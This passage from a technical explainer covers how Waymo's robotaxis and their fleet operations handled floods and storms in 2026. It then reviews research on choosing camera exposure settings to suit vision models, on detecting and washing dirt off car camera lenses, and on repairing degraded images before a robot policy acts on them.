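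A likelier difficulty is judging the water's depth. After a later flood in Atlanta, WSB-TV's *Waymos back online in Atlanta after flooding, safety concerns* (2026) reported that Waymo cars had got stuck or frozen because they could not gauge how deep the water was. Slowing down helps less here than in fog, because the water still hides the road at close range. The depth estimate can be as uncertain at the water's edge as it was 50 metres earlier, so the car needs a rule for how to act on such an estimate.

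One such rule compares the expected harm of stopping with that of driving on. Suppose stopping in the lane does 1 unit of harm, driving into impassable water does 50, and crossing shallow water does none. If p is the probability that the water is impassable, the expected harm of driving on is 50p, so the car should stop whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. On a fast road, another vehicle may hit a stationary car from behind, so an engineer might set the harm of stopping at 10, which raises the threshold to 20%. A car that estimates p at 10% would then stop on a side street but continue along the fast road.

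That would produce the pattern in the recall, although Waymo has not said that its software works this way. The calculation would also be incomplete, because driving into deep water at speed does more harm than rolling into it. If that harm also rises tenfold, the threshold goes back to 2%.

### The vehicle's loop and the fleet's loop

Two control loops determine whether a Waymo car ends up in water. A control loop is a cycle in which a system measures something, decides, acts and measures again. One runs inside each car, and the other runs at the company, where staff and software decide which cars drive, where and when.

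| | Vehicle's loop | Fleet's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The car's own sensors | Forecasts, official alerts, maps, the cars' locations |
| Time to act | Seconds | Minutes to days |
| Possible actions | Slow, stop, reroute | Close roads to the cars, reduce their number, pause service |
| Cost of too little caution | A car drives into water | Cars are still out when the streets flood |
| Cost of too much caution | A car blocks a passable lane | Riders lose the service on a day without floods |

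As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain. According to the recall report, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo had applied the remedy to all 3,791 cars by the end of 20 April, without taking them off the road.

The number of times cars drive into impassable water equals the number of times they encounter it multiplied by the share of encounters in which they drive in. If a fleet has 100 encounters a year and its cars drive into the water in one in ten, it has ten incidents. Restrictions that prevent 90 of the encounters would cut the incidents to about one, and so would software that made the cars a tenth as likely to drive in. But restrictions don't change how the cars behave in the ten remaining encounters, which the forecasts and maps missed.

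Waymo's process for pausing its fleet in bad weather may already have failed once, on 20 April. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, and the airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo had paused service in San Francisco the previous December and attributed that pause to a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The recall report gives no time of day for the San Antonio incident, so the car may have reached the water before the warnings were issued.

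Waymo also had earlier signs of the problem. About two weeks before, floodwater had stranded another of its empty cars in San Antonio. In September 2025, cars with passengers had got stuck during floods in Phoenix, and the company then paused service there for three days.

### Atlanta, a month after the update

On 20 May 2026, storms flooded streets in Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck. All of the recalled cars had received the interim remedy a month earlier. Waymo said the storm had developed too fast for its fleet to respond. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other internal triggers took effect.

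Waymo also told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the official alerts were "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). None of the other inputs produced a restriction in time either. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A restriction based on forecasts cannot cover that case, so the vehicle's loop must handle it alone.

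Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, was in a different Waymo car that day. Her trip should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours. The car first tried its fallback of pulling over for safety, which got it stuck in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped, and got out by itself after five to ten minutes. Under a bridge it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars moved more easily on the left. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out of the water at the car park and at the bridge.

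Driving into the water at normal speed is a different fault from the one in the recall. A car that does not slow down may not have detected the water at all, in which case a rule to stop after detecting it would not have helped. This inference relies on one passenger's impression of the speed. Waymo said that one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovering and "a handful" were held up for a while.

Waymo's cars could in principle warn the fleet faster than official alerts do. In 2022 Waymo described car sensors that detected drizzle too light for the local weather radar, and it used them to map where conditions were getting worse. TechYes' *Waymo av autonomous bad weather fog sf station* (2022) quotes the company's post. Similarly, the first car to detect deep water could close that road to the others, though this would not protect the first car.

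Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after the event. On 21 May it also halted service in Austin, Dallas and Houston because of the forecast. San Antonio had been closed to riders since April. "Short term, a pause is the responsible and right thing to do," Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, says in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Smith adds that a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather eventually, and Waymo will probably need to collect much more data on floods, including from cars with human drivers.

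### The return to San Antonio

Riders in Atlanta had the service back after a week, but those in San Antonio waited almost five months. On 10 May, Texas Public Radio reported in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) that the service was expected to return within days, but it did not resume until September. Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

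By then Waymo had changed both loops. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists alerts that react faster to heavy rain and software that detects floodwater better and adjusts the car's route. A spokesperson said in KSAT's *Are driverless cars 'Waymo' or way less expensive* (2026) that the company had also audited flood-prone areas.

It is unclear whether these changes are the final remedy for the recall. In May, Waymo reported that it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA replied that the company had to file an amended report describing it. Waymo may have filed that report since, but none has been found.

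The missing description matters because a company's statement that it has fixed a fault is weak evidence. NHTSA is examining another Waymo software update, from late 2025, that was meant to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Judging the flood update would require the share of encounters with impassable water in which the car stopped, before and after the update. That share can't be calculated from Waymo's weekly total of over half a million trips or from the known flood incidents, which are few and injured nobody.

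### Stopped cars in San Francisco

On Wednesday 18 November 2026, 58.7 mm of rain fell on central San Francisco, almost as much as the city normally gets in the whole month. Waymo said it had followed the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with the local emergency agencies, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had therefore acted before the streets flooded, but it had not withdrawn all the cars.

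At about 10:20 a.m. one of Waymo's robotaxis stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes. Stopping for the water may have been correct, but the car stood in the shallowest lane, one of the few other drivers could still use, and traffic backed up behind it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, also quotes a passenger, Edward Frazer, whose car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. Frazer could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and suspected that too many people were calling at once.

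Another passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, was in a car that stopped at a flooded junction while other drivers honked. Waymo's remote staff took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane. The company paused the service at around 11 a.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car that was disabled in floodwater and blocked traffic. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stuck Waymo cars. Human drivers also misjudged the water, and firefighters rescued two people from their cars that morning.

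Stopping is the obvious fallback for a car that cannot determine whether it is safe to continue. One car stopping on a dry day causes little disruption, but a storm makes many cars stop within the same hour, and they all need the same few people to get them moving again.

Suppose ten remote staff each take 15 minutes to free a car, or 40 cars an hour between them. If a storm stops 60 of a fleet's 100 cars within half an hour, the staff will have freed at most 20 by then, and the last of the other 40 will wait another hour. If the company had cut the fleet to 30 cars beforehand and the same share had stopped, 18 cars would have been stranded, and the staff could have freed them all in about half an hour. The cars use the same fallback in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the company's decision, hours earlier, about how many cars to keep on the road.

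The same problem had occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at junctions where a power cut had disabled the traffic lights. Some stopped in the middle, and Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. It also began sending information about power cuts to the whole fleet, so that a car at a dark junction could proceed more decisively. Here the fleet's loop changes how the vehicle's loop behaves, as well as where the car drives.

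Disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to more congestion on 4 July 2026, after which Lurie asked state regulators for rules on robotaxis during emergencies and large events (SFist, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

### Withdrawing before the storm

Waymo resumed service on 19 November. Three days later it announced another pause across the San Francisco Bay Area, to begin at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the expected flooding. The company cited public safety advice, unusually high tides and forecasts of severe storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary journeys.

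Lurie said the city had been talking to Waymo for several days and appreciated the decision. Waymo said it had paused service to keep roads clear for emergency crews, and that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. The company gave no return date and planned to restore service gradually as the weather improved.

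These choices affect different people. A car that enters deep water mainly endangers its passengers and anyone who has to rescue them, while a car that stops in a lane obstructs other drivers and emergency vehicles. Pausing the service loses Waymo fares and leaves riders to find other transport, in this case during Thanksgiving week. A company that considered only harm to its own cars and passengers would let its cars stop in traffic too readily and pause service too late, which may be why the city has pressed for rules on emergencies.

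An early pause avoids the first two problems only when the flood can be forecast. Forecasters saw the San Francisco storm coming days ahead, but the water in Atlanta arrived before any alert. Waymo could pause on weaker evidence, such as any forecast of heavy rain, but it would then lose many days of service when no street floods. If the cars could detect water depth better, Waymo could use a less cautious rule for pausing the fleet.

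A pause in service also does not keep every car off the road. It protects passengers, but a car can still drive into floodwater unless it is already parked on dry ground. On the night of 18 November, while the service was suspended, some Waymo cars drove to charging stations without passengers. Both cars caught by floodwater in San Antonio were empty, as was the one Waymo had to recover in Atlanta.

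## Cameras that choose their settings for the model

A camera can adjust how it records a scene before the model receives an image, so a change in light rarely calls for a measure as drastic as Waymo's, which protected its cars from floods by keeping them off certain roads. Most cameras adjust through automatic exposure, which is designed to produce pictures that look good to people. Some researchers instead choose the settings that suit the model and leave the model itself unchanged.

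### Shutter speed, gain and aperture

Three settings control a picture's brightness. Shutter speed determines how long the sensor collects light, and aperture is the width of the lens opening. Gain, which photographers call ISO, amplifies the sensor's signal along with much of its noise.

Doubling the exposure time or the gain doubles the brightness, so 32 milliseconds at a gain of 16 gives a picture as bright as 8 milliseconds at a gain of 64. The longer exposure collects four times as much light and has less noise, but it blurs anything that moves. Suppose a robot turns at one radian per second and its camera has a 60-degree view that is 640 pixels wide. The robot turns 1.8 degrees in 32 milliseconds, which blurs the image across about 20 pixels, compared with about 5 pixels in 8 milliseconds. A wider aperture collects more light without adding this blur, but keeps a narrower range of distances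 in focus.

Later processing cannot fully undo bad settings, because image restoration and Tesla's photon counting can use only what the sensor recorded. Better settings also do little against thick fog. In the first section's example, the fog's brightness would saturate the sensor long before it had collected enough light to reveal the pedestrian.

### A table of settings for each light level

An early system chose camera settings from a lookup table. In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos (2017) photographed five kinds of object, including a bicycle and a chair, at light levels from 50 to 3,200 lux. They used 64 combinations of shutter speed and gain at each level, ran four object detectors on the pictures, and recorded each detector's average precision for every combination. In use, a sensor measures the surrounding light, and the system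 looks up the combination that worked best for that detector at that level.

Three of the four detectors did better with this method than with automatic exposure. At the middle of three smoothing levels, an older detector that uses hand-designed features rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and a neural network called SPP-net rose from 0.63 to 0.69. R-CNN, another neural network, fell from 0.61 to 0.60, although Wu and Tsotsos count it among the improved detectors.

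The tables were noisy because there were so few objects. At 800 lux, 13 of the 64 combinations tied for best with one detector, so Wu and Tsotsos smoothed each table by averaging neighbouring entries. The method also needs labelled photographs for every pairing of camera and detector, and it uses only one brightness reading to describe the scene.

### Re-photographing ImageNet

Testing such methods on more varied pictures requires photographs of the same scene under many camera settings. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built such a collection, ImageNet-ES (for "environment and sensor"), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed 2,000 labelled pictures, one at a time, on a large screen in a dark room with two ceiling lamps, and took 202,000 photographs of the screen with the lamps on and off.

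The camera photographed each of the 1,000 test pictures under each lighting condition, five times with automatic exposure and 27 times with manual settings. The manual settings combined three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures. The brightest combination gives about 160,000 times as much exposure as the darkest, so some photographs are almost black or almost white.

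Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with automatic exposure, depending on the model, and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting. Automatic exposure was steadier, but its accuracy was low. ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly, but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. With the manual setting that did best on these test pictures, it classified 80.1% correctly. EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million parameters, scored 83.8% at its best setting, higher than the 79.1% for OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million parameters, on automatic exposure.

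The test may exaggerate how poorly automatic exposure performs, because a bright screen in a dark room can cause a meter that averages brightness over the frame to set the wrong exposure. Baek and colleagues also point out that a screen gives off its own light, while most real objects only reflect it.

Changing the model helped much less than changing the settings. Training ResNet-50 on some of the new photographs raised its accuracy across the 27 manual settings from 49.6% to 55.8%. Training it on digitally distorted pictures raised its score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of simulated corruptions, from 51.7% to 57.4%, but slightly lowered its score on the real photographs.

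### Why the best image can look wrong

Some of the photographs that models classified best were so pale that a person would struggle to recognize what they showed, while some taken at the settings where models did worst were easier to make out.

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and learns from its training pictures which features go with which label. An exposure that brings these numbers closer to the range they had in training can help the model even if the picture looks washed out. A picture that looks good to people can hurt the model if its noise or brightness distribution is unlike anything in the training set. The best exposure for the same object can therefore differ between models.

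Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, found that photographs taken with automatic exposure strongly activated features in a ResNet-50 that contributed little in the photographs that suited the model. Under three of their lighting conditions, settings that produced very dark or very bright pictures gave accuracies of 63.9% to 66.5%, while automatic exposure and a setting chosen for human eyes gave 20% to 48.6%.

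### How Lens chooses a setting

If the best setting depends on the model and the scene, one way to find it is to try several and let the model's output decide. The method of Baek and colleagues, called Lens, does this in four steps:

1. It selects a set of candidate settings.
2. The camera photographs the scene once with each candidate.
3. The model classifies all the photographs in one batch, and Lens records its confidence in each.
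4. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence, and the model's answer for that photograph becomes the output.

For a classifier that gives each class c a raw score f_c, the confidence is the largest value of e^(f_c) divided by the sum of e^(f_j) over all classes j. Lens needs no labels and no training. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a dog as "cat" with confidence 0.41 at a shutter speed of 1/1,000 of a second, "dog" with 0.88 at 1/60, and "dog" with 0.73 at 1/4. Lens keeps the photograph taken at 1/60 because it has the highest confidence.

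Trying all 27 settings takes time, so Baek and colleagues tested three ways of choosing fewer candidates to try. The first picks a given number of settings at random. The second divides the range of settings into blocks and picks at random from each, because neighbouring settings give similar pictures. With fewer than eight candidates, the second method uses a single block, so it is the same as the first. The third takes the settings with the fastest shutter speeds.

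A harder test, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses 1,000 of the pictures printed on plastic sheets, which reflect light as ordinary objects do. It contains 192,000 photographs of these prints, taken under six arrangements of the lamps. The table gives average accuracy over 12 versions of common models.

| Choice of setting | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
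| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting overall | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens with all 27 candidates | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The same models averaged 90.7% on the original pictures. Lens beat automatic exposure for every model on both collections. The largest gain was 46.5 points, for a ResNet-50 on the screen photographs. (The headline figure of 47.58 points compares Lens with a random setting, which is a weak opponent when many of the settings give nearly black pictures.)

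Lens also outperformed three methods that adjust the model to incoming images. With a ResNet-18 on the screen photographs, Lens scored 73.8%, while they scored 30.7% to 34.2%. The unadjusted model with automatic exposure scored 39.2%, higher than those three methods.

Lens had a smaller advantage over a single fixed setting than over automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues chose the fixed setting in hindsight, as the best on average across all the models and both collections. On the prints, it came within 1.5 points of Lens and was slightly better for three of the models. Much of the gain on the prints therefore came from replacing automatic exposure with any sensible setting for that studio, and less came from adapting to each picture. On the screen photographs, Lens beat the fixed setting by 12 points.

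### What the time figures leave out

Baek and colleagues give a capture time of 2.41 seconds for all 27 candidates, 0.53 seconds for six random ones and 0.16 seconds for the 18 fastest. These figures match the summed exposure times. Nine exposures of 1/4 second, nine of 1/60 and nine of 1/1,000 add up to 2.41 seconds, and removing the nine slowest leaves 0.16. The figures appear to leave out the time a camera needs to read out each picture and change its settings. At 30 frames per second, 18 photographs would take at least 0.6 seconds.

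The shortcuts also cost more accuracy on the prints than on the screen. These are the results for ResNet-18.

| Candidates | Exposure time | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 2.41 s | 73.8% | 34.6% |
| 6 at random | 0.53 s | 73.4% | 26.9% |
| 18 fastest | 0.16 s | 73.7% | 25.1% |

Accuracy on the prints was 2.9% with only the nine fastest candidate settings, all at 1/1,000 of a second. The prints, unlike the screen, were too dim for such short exposures. Saving time by favoring fast shutter speeds therefore works worst in dim light, where help with exposure is most needed.

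### When confidence picks the wrong photograph

Lens picks the photograph with the highest confidence, on the assumption that the model is most likely to classify that one correctly. The confidence doesn't need to be calibrated, because Lens only compares photographs of the same scene. If a model overstated its confidence by the same amount in every photograph, Lens would still choose the right one. Lens chooses wrongly when a bad photograph gets a higher confidence than a good one. If the model had answered "sheep" with confidence 0.93 for the overexposed picture in the earlier example, Lens would have discarded a correct answer with confidence 0.88.

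For 77.3% of the photographed prints, at least one of the 27 settings led the model to the right answer (last row of the first table), but Lens was right for only 59.8%. Lens therefore chose a setting that gave a wrong answer in nearly a quarter of the cases where a right one was possible. For the screen photographs, the share was about a tenth. Baek and colleagues attribute this gap to overconfidence. The gap probably overstates how much a better score could help, since a model that gets 27 attempts will sometimes be right by luck.

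They also tested four scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but these scores did much worse than confidence, at 47.2% to 53.4% for ResNet-18 against 73.8%. They are good at recognising objects from outside the training classes but much worse at judging exposure. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes, matched confidence. It is calculated from the same outputs and shares their errors.

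Confidence was therefore the best of the scores tested for these classifiers, but it could do worse with other models. The small vision-language models in the first section still had an average confidence of around 0.8 on a blank grey image. With such a model, Lens could select an almost blank photograph over a clear one of a difficult object. Lens also returns the highest-scoring photograph even when every candidate is useless, so a system that uses it still needs a runtime monitor.

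Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, first select photographs by how closely they resemble ordinary ImageNet pictures, instead of by the model's confidence. They measure this resemblance by comparing the mean and variance of the model's internal features. The model then classifies several altered copies of each chosen photograph, and a vote among the most certain predictions decides the answer. With the vision-language model CLIP, the method scored 87.9% on the screen photographs and 67.3% on the prints, compared with 82.5% and 61.1% for Lens.

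Some of that gain may come from voting rather than from the new measure, and the method still uses confidence to help filter the votes. It also needs several photographs of the same scene. Im and colleagues recommend it for static settings such as fixed security cameras and industrial inspection.

### Cameras that move

A moving camera cannot photograph the same scene 27 times. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 8 metres in the 0.53 seconds that six random exposures take. Baek and colleagues suggest that a faster version of Lens might use only one or two candidate settings. But with two random candidates, a ResNet-18 scored 15.3% on the prints, only slightly better than the 13.1% it scored with automatic exposure. Later methods instead predict a good setting from information they already have.

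The simplest method predicts brightness from exposure time with a straight line. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026) describes a camera in a vehicle that measures a person's heart rate from slight changes in the colour of the face. The camera runs at 45 frames per second and takes one short and one longer test exposure. Within the sensor's normal range, brightness I depends on exposure time T as I = kT + b, so two measurements determine k and b. If 2 milliseconds gave a brightness of 40 and 6 milliseconds gave 100, then k would be 15 and b would be 10, and a target of 130 would need 8 milliseconds. The camera uses the calculated exposure time for the third frame, so the cycle takes a fifteenth of a second. But someone has to specify the target brightness beforehand, and the right brightness for a recognition model is unknown.

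Choi, Park and Kim (2026), in *Artificial Tripartite Intelligence*, combined a fixed rule with learning. They mounted a phone on a small car that drove around a track and had to identify one object per lap. The rule lowers the maximum exposure time when the phone's motion sensors detect faster movement. In very dim light it also sets a minimum exposure time, because a blurred picture is more useful than a black one. It then raises the gain to compensate for the limited exposure, up to a limit on noise.

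A learning algorithm refines the rule by adjusting the exposure and gain by at most one step. It learns which adjustment works best for each of 25 combinations of motion and light. The reward for each lap gives 90% weight to the model's highest confidence and 10% to the sharpness of the frame where that confidence occurred. After 270 laps with a teddy bear, the researchers stored the result in a lookup table like Wu and Tsotsos's, but with motion included. The phone then needs no trial photographs.

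Across eight objects, a small classifier on the phone identified the object correctly on 50% of laps with automatic exposure, 77.8% with the rule alone and 80.3% with the learned adjustments. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule, which doesn't use confidence. The last 2.5 points are 10 laps out of 400 and could be chance, although the adjustments added 7.2 points with a different classifier. When the lights switched between dark and bright on every lap, the classifier recognised the teddy bear, which the system had practised on, every time, compared with 64% of the time with automatic exposure. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that raw confidence is often too high and call for better measures of when the model is reliable.

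In *ADEPT*, Kim, Yang and Kim (2026) used a robot whose model estimates the distance to every point in a single image. They drove it along the same route with 16 combinations of exposure and gain while a depth camera measured the true distances. For each viewpoint, they found the setting with the smallest error. Instead of using confidence, they then trained a small network to predict, from one photograph, how much the model's distances would differ from those it would have produced at the best setting.

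In use, the network scores each frame as it arrives. A statistical model combines the recent scores, giving newer frames more weight, to estimate how well each setting would work next. A separate rule limits the exposure to 16 milliseconds when the robot moves fast or turns, and to 8 milliseconds when it spins.

In rooms with a new arrangement of objects, the setting the network selected gave an error that was on average 11.5% above the lowest available. Selecting settings with two standard estimates of a model's uncertainty gave errors 27% and 59% above the lowest. While the robot was driving, its average depth error was 14.6% lower than with automatic exposure, and it was lower in each of the nine combinations of room and lighting. The gain is far smaller than those on ImageNet-ES. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but automatic exposure clearly worked better in a furnished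 room than in front of a screen in the dark.

The method has drawbacks that Lens avoids. It needs measured distances for training, and the researchers entered the light level by hand. Each cycle took about 0.3 seconds, including 0.2 seconds for the depth model, so a robot moving at one metre per second would travel about 30 centimetres between frames. Changing the camera's settings took 0.06 seconds on average, which supports the suspicion that the capture times for Lens are too low.

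Lens, its successor with voting, the phone experiment and *ADEPT* share an author, Hyung-Sin Kim of Seoul National University. The main results of the first three are for classifying single objects. Baek and colleagues also tried Lens on object detection, but compared only example pictures. None of the four studies included an outdoor test of a road vehicle.

Some road scenes vary too much in brightness for any single exposure setting. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) points out that conventional exposure control gives a camera only one setting at each instant. When the sun is low, an exposure short enough for the sky can leave a car in the shade almost black, and one long enough for the car can turn the sky and everything near the sun white. Setting the exposure separately for each pixel would avoid this trade-off, but it requires a different kind of sensor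 control from the one these methods use.

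## Dirty, dark and missing camera images: cleaning, repair and fallback

No exposure setting helps when mud covers the lens, because the mud blocks the light before it reaches the sensor. The machine can wash the lens, ignore part of the image, repair the image with software or continue without that camera. The right choice depends on how much of the view is left, which is why much of the early work went into measuring the dirt.

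### Finding dirt on a car's cameras

Many cars have four wide-angle cameras on the outside, where mud, spray and snow easily reach them. Engineers at Valeo, a French supplier of car parts, call dirt on these lenses soiling. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) divides it into two classes. Opaque soiling hides everything behind it, while transparent soiling blurs or distorts the view but lets the colours through. The class depends on the effect, not the substance, so a water drop can count as opaque.

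Valeo's neural network divides the image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and labels each one. It detected about 99% of the soiled tiles, but only 59% to 71% of the tiles it flagged were soiled, depending on the camera. Valeo released 5,000 of its 76,448 labelled images through *WoodScape* (2019), a driving-image collection that includes the first public dataset for detecting soiled camera lenses.

*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) added a semi-transparent class and replaced each tile's single label with coverage, the share of the tile's area that belongs to each class. In one example, a tile is 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. A detector that reports only the largest class labels this tile clean, although dirt covers 53% of it. The earlier method washed the lens when most tiles had some label other than clean, so it would never wash a lens if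 every tile were like this one. With coverage, engineers can set a threshold on the dirty area. The coverage estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

Das and colleagues also tested simple labels on about 187,000 tiles. Fewer than 1% of the soiled tiles passed as clean, but 9% of the clean tiles received a soiling label. A third of the test tiles were soiled, so 85% of the tiles with a soiling label were actually soiled. If one tile in a hundred were soiled on an ordinary drive and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 10%.

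Clouds and sun glare can cause false alarms because they look like opaque dirt, and motion blur can look like transparent dirt. Washing fixes none of these. The detector also labelled 17% of the tiles with transparent dirt as opaque, and the people who labelled the images did not always agree either.

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, labelled each pixel instead of each tile. Their best network in the main comparison labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly, compared with 87.4% accuracy for the Valeo tile method. The figures are not directly comparable because Valeo used its full private collection, while Beránek and colleagues had only the public images.

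Beránek and colleagues also found serious faults in how those images had been split and labelled. The cameras had recorded seven or eight consecutive frames of each scene, and Valeo had divided these between the training and test sets, so a network could score well by recognising a scene it had already seen. They made a new split that kept each sequence in a single set. They also judged the labels of about 2,600 of the 5,000 images to be wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent. They left the original labels in their test set, so the 94.0% partly measures agreement with doubtful labels.

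### Washing the lens or ignoring part of the image

The Valeo cleaning system sprays warm water, which also removes ice, and some systems add a blower to clear the remaining drops. The water tank is small and needs regular refilling, so Uřičář and colleagues want few false alarms. If false alarms empty the tank, the car cannot wash off real mud later.

Washing can also trigger the soiling detector. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), a thesis that uses the same data, counts detergent foam as soiling. A system that checks the lens straight after a wash could detect its own foam and wash again. A short wait would avoid this, and the check would then help distinguish mud, which should shrink after a wash, from glare, which stays the same. If two washes change nothing, the car should stop spraying and respond another way, such as by slowing down.

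A car can also keep using the clean part of the image. Older vision algorithms examine small patches of the image, so engineers can switch them off where the lens is dirty. Neural networks combine information from across the image, so mud in one corner may change the output elsewhere. In 2019, Uřičář and colleagues knew of no study of this effect. With either kind of algorithm, the rest of the car's software has to treat an ignored region as unknown. If the detector reports no pedestrians there, the car may steer into an area its camera cannot see.

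### How much cleaning helps

These studies measured how well software finds dirt, not whether washing improves decisions. The clearest measurement of cleaning comes from a small compressed-air test. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) fitted a research car with a blower, tubes and a nozzle that sends a curtain of air across the lens. The parts cost less than 100 euros. The air blows continuously, so the system needs no soiling detector.

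Sabry and colleagues recorded 100 seconds of video in each of three conditions and ran a small pedestrian detector on the frames. It found the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain and 41.6% in rain with the air curtain. The curtain recovered a little over a third of the detection rate lost in rain. Rain in the air and poor light, which no lens cleaner can remove, may explain part of the remaining loss. The test used one camera in December rain, and the rain may have changed between recordings. They did not connect the detector to the car's brakes or steering.

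Simulated dirt would allow larger tests, but the simulation has to match the kind of dirt. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) takes the shapes of dirt patches from *WoodScape* and applies them to another collection of driving images. Each new image is I(1 − M) + G ∗ (I M), where I is the original image, M is a soft-edged mask that is 1 under the dirt and 0 elsewhere, and G ∗ stands for blurring. The dirty areas contain a blurred copy of what lies behind them. That suits a film of mist, but mud would block the view completely, so a model could pass this test and still fail when mud covers the lens.

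Tests on single cameras also don't measure how much other sensors might help. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) notes that earlier soiling research had not examined systems that combine data from several sensors into one overhead view of the road.

### Repairing the image before a robot acts

Software can try to repair the image instead. *SoildNet* (2019), another early work on soiling, questioned whether image repair could run fast enough on a low-power car chip. Speed is less of an obstacle on current robots. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a repair system, ACO-MoE, that takes about 2.5 milliseconds per step on a robot's computer.

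ACO-MoE sits between the cameras and the policy, the model that turns images and an instruction into arm movements. The policy is frozen, meaning that its training is finished and the researchers leave it unchanged. For each frame, ACO-MoE works as follows:

1. An encoder condenses the image into a set of features.
2. A router uses the features to select one of seven repair networks, called experts.
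3. The selected expert computes a correction for every pixel and adds it to the image.
4. The policy receives the repaired image.

Fang and colleagues trained the system on clean frames from robot demonstrations, paired with copies that they had damaged with software. They simulated rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and compression. They did not assign experts to types of damage, but the router learned to separate the types. In the trials with simulated damage, the router made the expected choice in 11,687 of 11,688 decisions.

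The robot was an arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. It had to put a cube in a blue box or a cup on a coaster. Its policy, π0.5, has about three billion parameters.

| Condition | Cube, no repair | Cube, repaired | Cup, no repair | Cup, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulated motion blur | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
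| Dim room with added noise | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Simulated low light | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With blurred images and no repair, the gripper reached the object and then repeatedly opened and closed without grasping it. In the dim room, the arm hardly approached the objects.

The complete image pipeline took 5.5 to 9.7 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between actions, so ACO-MoE can process every frame and doesn't need a runtime monitor to turn it on. It also handles the return to clean images well, because it treats each frame separately and changed the policy's planned joint angles by only 0.015 degrees on average when frames were clean.

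### The dim room and the simulated dark

The dim room was darker than the simulation, which could be part of why real darkness looks much harder than simulated darkness in the table. Under normal lighting, the fixed camera's frames averaged about 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The simulation kept 28% of the brightness, so its frames would have averaged about 36, while the frames from the dim room averaged 15 to 19. The dim room was also darker than the strongest darkness in the training data, which kept 20% of the brightness, or about 26 on this scale.

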